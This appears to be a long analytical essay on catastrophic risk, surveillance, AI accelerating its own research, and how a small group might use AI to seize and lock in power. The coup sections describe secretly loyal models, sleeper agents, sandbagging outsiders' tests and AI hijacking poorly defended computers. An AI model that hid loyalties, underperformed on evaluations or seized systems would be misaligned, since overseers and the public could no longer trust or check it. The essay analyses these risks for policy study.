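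One home-made atomic bomb has a low spill-over share because it destroys one city. The danger comes from thousands of people using such bombs. Bostrom's biological version is a purer case of high spill-over, because a single success anywhere would be enough. He thinks most cities would probably escape if the same five people could make only one small nuclear bomb in their year of work.

Bostrom sets a low threshold for devastation because he thinks that preventing the death of even 15 per cent of humanity could justify drastic measures. His hypothesis could therefore be true as he states it while the spill-over share, which counts only total losses, stayed low. He mentions a stricter version about permanent ruin, but most of his examples support the weaker one.

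Bostrom finds the milder remedies inadequate. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, for example, might reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon will let one person kill a million people or everybody, and if it is everybody, one remaining person who wants to use it is enough. So he considers two much stronger remedies. The first is policing that could stop almost any individual in time. In his most extreme sketch, everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to bind states, because a pandemic that began in one country that refused to police its citizens could kill people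 everywhere.

The model helps to explain why he wants both. Merging two hundred governments into one reduces the number of states that could start a disaster, but not the number of individuals who could. If ordinary people could make the weapon, a world government without intensive policing would add its own risk of failure to theirs. A government is also made up of many actors. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases that controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

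He concludes that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason to build these institutions, but he stops short of saying the world should build them, because he leaves aside the reasons against. One is that a harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government and never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. Since he concedes this risk to Hanson, they disagree mostly about how likely the dangerous technologies are and how much weight to give dangers that nobody has seen yet.

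### Hanson's reply

Hanson's main complaint, in his post on Overcoming Bias, is that Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of strong government. Bostrom's reason was that they were already well known. Hanson answered that scholars who search the distant future for new reasons to want more government should search equally hard for new reasons to want less. One such reason is that a government without competitors can decay. In the model's terms, Bostrom examines *n* and *s* carefully but never estimates *Q*.

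Hanson also warned, quoting the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law", that policy built around extreme and unlikely scenarios may turn out badly. He thought it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less. He added that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially poorly, citing the response to fears about nanotechnology. He suggested making government work better, so that people could have more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

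These are good reasons to resist a rush towards world government. They are less useful for deciding what to do if the dangerous technology does arrive, because Bostrom is still right that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a blogger could post the recipe for a weapon in an afternoon.

The factual dispute is whether small groups are becoming more destructive. Besides Sandberg's comparison of rifles and nuclear weapons, Hanson quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Sandberg explained this by saying that the heaviest weapons need large support teams. That need was a reasonable safeguard to rely on in 2018, but it is weaker now that AI agents can do some of the work of a skilled team, although they cannot yet supply materials such as plutonium. One of Hanson's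 readers raised a separate objection, that measuring lethality per dollar overlooks attackers who steal their weapons.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives a reason to distrust any such record. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and a chart of the power of explosives up to 1944 would have supported his prediction. Nielsen argues that nature's safety record is no more reassuring, because chance explores very few of the ways to arrange matter, while a scientist who understands the subject can look for the dangerous ones.

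To show how such a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a fire that burns across the planet, because hot magnesium can take the oxygen it needs from carbon dioxide. Nielsen calls simple and hugely destructive methods like this "recipes for ruin", and he thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk stem from the question of whether they exist on Earth. The opposite view, which he calls the friendly world hypothesis, is that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is today. He held that view for most of his life and now doubts it.

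The danger a technology poses need not be fixed by physics, because a society can make itself less vulnerable. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on the immunity people already have. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* uses this point to argue for freedom. It proposes defending against biological attack with cheap vaccines and better protective equipment instead of surveillance. It also claims that the antidote to a dangerous technology is more likely to arrive in time when more inventors are working at once. If so, having many actors would itself lower the spill-over share.

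The second claim is weaker than it looks. The essay uses Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If inventors draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes no later than the black ball rises only to about 50.5 per cent. Faster progress helps more when a weapon is not used until some time after its discovery, because the antidote might arrive first, but if someone would use the weapon within weeks, the defence has to exist already.

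The same essay attacks Bostrom's remedy by arguing that *Q* would be high. States have caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own people, and a world surveillance state would have to crush dissent to stay in power. If 15 per cent of humanity resisted and the government killed them, the killings would meet Bostrom's own definition of devastation. Such a massacre would be terrible, but it would not be a total loss of humanity's future. The stronger argument for a high *Q* is that a frightened world government could impose permanent stagnation without killing anyone.

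### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that newcomers replace failed actors within a decade. Without replacement, ten actors that fail independently would have about a 1 per cent chance of all failing within 1,000 years, instead of almost none. The model also treats a spill-over as permanent. If Hanson is right that humanity would recover from a nuclear war, nuclear weapons contribute much less to *s* than their immediate death toll suggests.

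Real actors are also unequal. One can account for this by multiplying each actor's chance of failing by its spill-over share and adding the results. Suppose nine careful actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing per decade and one reckless actor has a 9.1 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent. But if all ten have equal spill-over shares, the reckless actor accounts for 91 per cent of the spill-over danger, so restraining it would do far more good than merging the other nine.

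Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses this kind of addition to argue that people worry too much about superintelligent AI. He starts with 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, which gives civilisation a median survival time of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance would shorten that time by only 28 days.

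The result depends on giving a superintelligence the same chance as a biologist. Sotos also considers a malevolent one with a 5 per cent chance per year, which he calculates is equivalent to 50,000 additional biologists. By his formula, that would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He still ranks it second because he expects 50,000 people to acquire the means before malevolent software appears. But he also expects specialised software to put dangerous biology within reach of more people, and a widely available AI system could do this without hostile aims of its own.

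Finally, the model holds *q* fixed while *n* changes, although rivals affect how careful each actor is. With *b* at 10 per cent and *s* at 5 per cent, ten actors were safer than a singleton with a 1 per cent risk. If racing doubled each actor's chance of failing to 2 per cent, their combined risk would be 1.2 per cent per decade and the singleton would be safer. If competition instead halved each actor's chance by punishing small mistakes early, the ten would remain safer until the spill-over share reached 19 per cent.

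## Whether AI lets one developer or state pull far ahead

Several companies and states now develop AI independently. That number could fall to one if a single developer's systems improved so quickly that nobody else could catch up or resist. People who expect this usually point out that AI can do AI research. A developer whose AI speeds up its research gets better AI sooner, which speeds up its research further. If this continued long enough, a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming advantage.

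### The research feedback loop

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quantifies the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A model's abilities depend on how much computation its developer spends on training and on how good the training methods are. A method that halves the computation needed for a result is worth as much as doubling the number of computers. Researchers find such methods by coming up with ideas and running experiments to test them, which also takes a lot of computation. AI adds research labour by writing code, running experiments and helping to choose the next one. Developers use the improved methods to train the next model, which does the same work faster.

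In this loop, a large increase in research labour produces a much smaller increase in overall progress. Suppose AI doubles the overall rate of progress while training computation grows no faster than before. Better methods must then arrive more than twice as fast, because they are only one part of progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is right if better methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of all progress. Finding better methods takes computation for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, then tripling output with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Allowing also for the easiest discoveries coming first, Cotra guesses that AI would now have to multiply the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten to double the company's progress. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure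 at about twelve.

So limited computing power greatly slows progress. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace of new methods again would take another fourfold increase in labour, unless the developer also bought more computers.

Work that AI cannot speed up also limits how fast a developer can pull ahead. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to build, and neither activity can replace the other. Even instant coding would then only double their output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this limit in a post after Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Eight is well above two, so either AI has sped up the other work as well or much of the extra code adds little. A commenter on Kwa's post described the second possibility,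 saying that a team can now test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

The loop keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds more research labour than the next improvement requires. If it adds less, progress speeds up for a while and then settles down.

Even a leader whose AI is improving itself faster and faster may not get far ahead, because a follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or train a model on the answers the leader's model gives to customers. A thief who copied the numbers that make up a finished model could erase the lead in a day, though running the model would still take a great many computers.

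### How a three-month lead can grow

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, where ability means the length of task a model can reliably complete alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. At the faster pace, a three-month lead means the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The table shows what happens to this lead after a year.

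| Rate of progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level | Leader's advantage in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer speeds up | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Both double their pace on the same day | 1.5 months | 1.7 times |
| Each doubles its pace on reaching the leader's starting level | 3 months | 2.8 times |
| For both, each doubling of ability takes 20% less time than the last | 3 months | 4.3 times |
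| Only the leader doubles its pace | 15 months | 13 times |

When progress keeps accelerating, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability widens. If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last and the follower stays three months behind, the leader is 17 times as capable as the follower after fifteen months. The formula gives the leader infinitely many doublings after seventeen months, so something would have to slow progress before then. The later that happened, the larger the gap would become.

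The lead in months grows only if the leader speeds up and the follower does not. For that to last a year, the follower would have to learn almost nothing from the leader and fail to build a similar loop.

### One private breakthrough or thousands of small ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over this question, starting in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Yudkowsky thought one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely and used an imaginary company called UberTool to explain why.

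Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions on improving them and keep the results to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart never said that his team might take over the world, but it was early, skilled and working on the right technology. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a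 glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

UberTool also has to avoid trade, which real companies can hardly do. When firms need inputs from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. A developer that sells access to its best model makes its customers more productive, and spending the proceeds on chips and electricity helps those suppliers expand and serve its rivals. If it kept its best model to itself, it would lose the income that pays for its computers.

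Hanson listed other factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the next best. Leaks, shared technical standards and a larger number of competitors narrow the lead. The lead widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if early winners gain an advantage in later rounds. He found the historical trend reassuring. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but the first farmers and the first industrialists won far less completely. He believed this was mainly because information had become harder to keep private.

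Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the team members' brains, which stayed the same even though better software helped the team. Scientists have improved almost everything except their own brains, and natural selection has rarely changed its own workings. An AI able to redesign itself would have no such fixed part. He also doubted that returns would diminish quickly, because evolution turned apes into humans under roughly constant pressure, and each step does not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the one before.

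Hanson answered that if such deep changes drove growth, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates much more than farming or industry did. But all three seem to have raised them by similar amounts. He added that an AI able to change itself might not know which changes would help.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is much better now than in 2008. The fullest public study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives details of the method. Starting in August, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI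 use.

The main measurement uses an index that combines scores on many tests. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

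METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

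Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The figures also come from tests with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work.

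Anthropic's own estimates lend some support to the doubling. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

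Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three figures that every developer could publish. The other two are how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26 per cent of internal AI research and development"). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It used its model Claude to study how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model to grade the AI's share from no involvement to full autonomy.

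By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did no category of work with full autonomy. Claude also did the grading, which is a weakness of the method, but a consistent bias would not explain such a steep rise in six months. The Next Web reports a narrower test of judgement. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

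Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, has extrapolated from Anthropic's figures. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks that research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). His projection uses only a few months of data, but cautious forecasts have also done badly recently. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

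### Whether anyone is pulling away

Anthropic's acceleration makes a singleton more likely only if its rivals are not accelerating as well, but at least one of them is. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the spring of 2026, estimated that AI was making research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR's figure for the whole industry is harder to interpret. When METR included other developers' models in its index, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic really is speeding up more than the others, which would matter most for the number of independent actors.

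So far, though, leads have been short. In the newsletter Understanding AI's list of the longest programming tasks that successive models could complete, OpenAI held the record from GPT-3.5, which managed tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, to the GPT-5 series, which managed tasks of several hours. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, twice as long as those OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could complete. GPT-5.2 had come out two months earlier. If task length doubles every four months, ordinary progress over those two months explains about half of the jump, and the rest amounts to a lead of roughly two months. By late November Parekh was scoring the two companies' models as equal.

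OpenAI's early lead in revenue also did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. By November Anthropic had the larger revenue.

Chinese developers are further behind, but their models trail the best American ones by only months. They make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Todd argues that fierce competition from open models keeps prices down, which limits how much a leader can earn from a small advantage.

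The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, is a good test of the 2008 debate. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it studied, and attributed it to reasoning models. Yudkowsky would expect one idea to make such a large difference. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model in January 2025, and other developers soon had their own, as Hanson would expect.

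Hanson has been right so far about how quickly advances spread. The leading companies also employ thousands of people and sell their models to the public, unlike a small team working in private. But Yudkowsky was apparently right that a team's tools could make it radically better at improving those tools, which Hanson doubted. Anthropic's tools seem to do this, although Engelbart's did not. Hanson's argument therefore depends more on leaks, imitation and trade.

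The conditions that keep developers close together could weaken. Anthropic said that it removed evidence from METR's assessment because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right, it has insights that its rivals lack, and it is trying to keep them private. Developers also use models internally that they have not released. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the recent acceleration is visible only when these internal models are counted. A comparison of public models could therefore miss a lead until it was large. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes even public models increasingly difficult to compare.

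### From better models to a decisive lead

A decisive lead is an advantage large enough for one actor to overpower all others combined. Having the best model is not enough to guarantee such a lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and Soviet spies had already copied important parts of the design.

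A developer or state with much better AI would need to turn that advantage into physical power before its rivals caught up. A model might design a superior weapon in a week, but its owner would still have to find materials, build factories, test the weapon and deploy it in large numbers. If that took two years, a rival three months behind in AI could have a comparable weapon three months after the leader. The leader would gain a decisive advantage only if its lead kept growing, if AI made construction much faster, or if three months were enough to win.

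Nuclear weapons make a quick victory very hard. A country with missile submarines could still retaliate after losing most of its army, so an actor with a lead in AI would have to find and disable the submarines or be able to stop their missiles. It would also have to do this without frightening the other powers into attacking first.

Attacking computers is the most plausible shortcut, because it needs no new factories. Yudkowsky suggested during the debate that an AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. A leader could also turn a short lead into a long one by sabotaging its rivals' research. Success would depend on how many serious flaws the defenders have left unrepaired, and they will have AI to help them too.

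An economic lead would take longer. In UberTool's plan, low costs are enough to dominate most industries, but a real company would also need land, machinery, raw materials and permission to operate. Anthropic's revenue of about $81 billion a year would have to grow a thousandfold to reach $81 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the world now produces. At the tenfold annual pace Todd measured in the spring, that would take three years, but the company's growth has since slowed. Other governments could tax it, regulate it or shut it out of their markets long before it reached that size.

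A company would also have to overpower its own government or win its support. States already have armies, intelligence services and the legal power to seize property, so a government that took over its country's leading developers would start much closer to a decisive lead than any developer could get alone. Such a government could also merge competing research programmes, reducing the number of independent actors even if none of them had pulled ahead.

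## How a small group could take and keep control

The plotters who tried to remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but the KGB's commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and most citizens to comply. If enough of them refuse, a ruler can do very little. Anthropic makes this point in its guidelines for its Claude models, and warns that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might have refused. Large projects have also needed many workers. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. The leaders of such projects have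 to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with AI systems that always obeyed.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with a power grab. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse even if Anthropic asks for help. But this safeguard would depend on whoever trains the model. A million copies of one model would also probably all make the same decision, unlike soldiers in an army, who each decide separately whether to fire on a crowd.

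### Taking control by force

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone might use AI to overthrow a government. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The paper considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

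Open loyalty could come about without any conspiracy. Suppose an army that feels threatened by a rival power replaces its soldiers with robots. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, but never specifies which takes priority. If the head of state later orders them to surround the parliament, they might obey. Setting the priority in advance would be hard. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. Robots that could stop a coup would have to refuse orders that their commander insisted were lawful, and many people would not trust a machine to make that judgement, especially in a war. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the head of state may not even agree on what the law is.

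Secret loyalty takes more planning. The head of a company that had replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successors and make them loyal too, and eventually an army would buy weapons that one of them had designed. The army would test the weapons first, but its tests might miss the hidden loyalty if the company's AI was much better than the testers' AI. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it.

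In April 2025 the Forethought researchers thought it would be very difficult to hide such a loyalty in a prominent model, because too many people would be involved. As AI takes over research, fewer people need to be involved. In August 2026 people still supervised the research that Claude led at Anthropic, so a plotter would have had to get past them.

Exclusive access to the best AI models would help a plotter even if the army still relied on human soldiers. Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons to keep superhuman hacking or weapons design away from the public. A chief executive or a president might still demand unrestricted use. Once AI did the research, few employees would need access to the best models, and a handful of people could have abilities that nobody else knew about. They could even hide those abilities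 by telling a model to do badly on outsiders' tests.

A small group might hack many military systems at once, which would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of them and left the same flaws in each. It might also build a secret force of drones in automated factories. It would not have to defeat the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because they could keep other units from intervening.

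The three conditions also reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI researchers could build secret loyalties into models, and a secretly loyal model could give its master its full abilities while withholding them from everyone else.

Taking and keeping control is harder when several groups have comparable AI systems, because one group can use its own to detect or resist a coup by another. The Forethought researchers think the danger is much greater with a single leading project but still serious with several, because executives and officials could abuse their positions in any of them. Safety measures that restrict powerful models to fewer people could therefore make a coup easier.

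A coup takes over only one country, however, so the number of independent states would stay the same unless the new dictator had a large enough lead in AI to dominate the others. The immediate loss would be inside the country, where courts, legislators and journalists could no longer stop the dictator's mistakes.

### Taking control slowly

Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours article, thinks power could become just as concentrated without a coup. In an interview recorded in December 2025, she described to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi how this could happen.

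One route to control is wealth. Most people have some bargaining power because they can sell their labour, which nobody can confiscate. A billionaire who wants a lot of work done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow. With AI, the billionaire could instead buy computers to run copies of a model, and the copies would earn money to buy more computers. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, governments would also lose a practical reason to keep their citizens healthy and content. The Forethought researchers compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they do not need their people's taxes.

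A small group could also take or keep control by shaping what people know. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that people will have to rely on AI to identify what deserves attention. Whoever controlled those systems could influence what journalists and judges believe. Qureshi asked why people would trust an AI's account of the powerful. Hadshar answered that people believe much of what they read on the internet, because they have learned which parts of it to trust. She conceded that if AI became unreliable enough, people might stop using it and be safer as a result, but she worries about distortion too mild to make them stop.

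Qureshi also doubted that people in a democracy would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar does not expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagines political parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so that every candidate approves of those companies. In her scenario, nobody has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the most generous benefits. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and most people accept this because they are getting richer.

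Hadshar offers this scenario as an illustration, and several things would make it harder to carry out. Almost everyone would lose influence, including executives at companies that had fallen behind, which gives many powerful people a reason to resist. AI could also help large numbers of ordinary people organise. 80,000 Hours adds that commercial competition might keep good models available to everyone. The experts it consulted disagree about whether coups, wealth or weakened public understanding is the greatest danger.

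The slow routes might also end with many powerful organisations instead of one. Citizens would have lost control of their governments, but Hanson's protection would remain, because the organisations would still be rivals and one could survive another's ruin.

### Why past dictatorships ended

Anyone who gained sole control would still have to keep it, and the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries defeated it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began introducing markets. Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib in 2005 whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world has been lucky.

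Caplan thinks luck played a large part. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that revolutions bring the most ruthless believers to power, so the outlook is bleak until the founding generation dies. In his view, China could easily have had a second fanatic after Mao. On Econlib in 2009, he claimed that Soviet communism "could have lasted forever" with strict internal security and nuclear weapons. He thinks it fell because Gorbachev, who belonged to a less committed generation, tried to reform it.

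That generation had lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Caplan's point about succession therefore depends on his point about rivals, since new leaders are more likely to doubt the system if they can see a better one. Hadshar gives rivals even more weight. She told Qureshi that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, and that a ruler of the whole world would face neither danger.

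North Korea is a difficult case for both of them. Power there passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, although a much richer and freer country lies just across the border. The regime kept control by cutting most of its people off from foreign news and travel, and the country stayed poor. So a totalitarian state can survive both succession and comparison with its neighbours, at least for several decades, but it falls far behind them, as Caplan predicted.

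Some evidence also suggests that the death of leaders matters less than Caplan thinks. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first. But that average includes many weak rulers, and Caplan is concerned with totalitarian ones, who are much harder to overthrow; Stalin and Mao, for example, both ruled until they died.

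In 2008, Caplan wrote on Econlib that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he called the figure a guess. He had already said that the great technological danger was anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and AI might solve it completely.

### How AI could preserve a ruler's aims

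*Lock-in* means that an institution or set of values can no longer be removed or changed. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could make it possible for lock-in to last millions of years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.) The argument has four steps.

The ruler first has to record what he wants. A written constitution cannot settle cases its writers never imagined, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AI that had studied the ruler's views in great detail could answer such questions, and its owners could store it almost perfectly. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in a particular digit, and the errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. With five copies, this falls to about once in 100 million.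 If the copies were kept on different continents, some would also survive any local disaster.

He then needs AI systems that pursue those aims. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but his problem would be easier than the one today's developers face, because human-level systems would be enough and, with no competitors, he could test them for as long as he liked. According to the essay, failure would probably leave AI systems with unintended aims in power rather than restore normal politics.

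The third step is to stop those aims from changing as the systems learn. The institution could keep the original overseer unchanged and start a fresh copy of it for each important decision. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their verdicts, so that the decision did not depend on how the facts were presented to one copy. It could restart ordinary AI workers often, and have less experienced copies supervise any that needed to keep learning. It could ban any argument that kept changing the overseers' minds. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

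Finally, the institution has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Its overseers would not age, so there would be no succession, and loyal machines would replace soldiers who might mutiny. If it already had unchallenged military and economic power, it would have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, forming a rival power or leaving for other planets.

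The essay presents the arguments about storage and dominance as solid, and the claim that someone could rule out every source of change in an AI's aims as less certain. It is mainly about what is possible, not what is likely. But a ruler could proceed in stages, making his position safe for a few decades and using that time to extend it to centuries.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson had objected to similar claims by the philosopher William MacAskill. He points out that immortality does not keep values the same. Cities, companies and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but it degrades over time. He also doubts that any one power will get far enough ahead to impose its values on everyone.

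Restarting the overseers partly answers this objection, because the alterations that make software rot would never build up. But a program that nobody touches becomes less useful as the world around it changes. A ruler would therefore have to choose between letting his overseers learn, which risks drift, and freezing them, which leaves them out of date. A ruler without rivals could avoid this choice by also stopping the rest of the world from changing. So lock-in is much more plausible for a singleton than for one power among several.

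Hanson fears that people will create a central authority on purpose, to limit competition and protect their current values. He expects that such an authority would make the world's values converge much sooner than competition would.

Several powers could also lock in their positions together. Hadshar suggests they might have AI systems enforce a permanent division of territory and resources. If one of them later ruined itself, the others would survive, but the agreement might forbid them to move in and rebuild. Such a ban would remove much of the protection that comes from having rivals.

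### Whether a lasting ruler would destroy itself

A civilisation can destroy itself even under a ruler who can last a million years. The regime's overseers could keep enforcing the founder's rules while the population dwindled to nothing, or ban research that would have prevented a disaster. Either would be a total loss, even though nobody had overthrown the regime.

Hanson thinks this danger grows as governments become more capable. He invented futarchy, in which people would vote on goals and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He hopes it would be far more competent than any existing form of government. But in *Dangers of Competent Governance* he admits that most societies might use it to pursue goals that do not help them survive. A competent government would reach a harmful goal sooner than a clumsy one. Societies with better goals would also improve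 faster, so the gap between the best and the worst would widen. Hanson expects this to be good in the long run, after a possibly painful transition.

A society's self-destruction would be good only if there were several societies to select from, and a world government would leave only one. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had not been worried about a near-term world government, because existing kinds of government seem too incompetent to run the whole world for long. Futarchy or a large workforce of capable AI systems could remove that safeguard.

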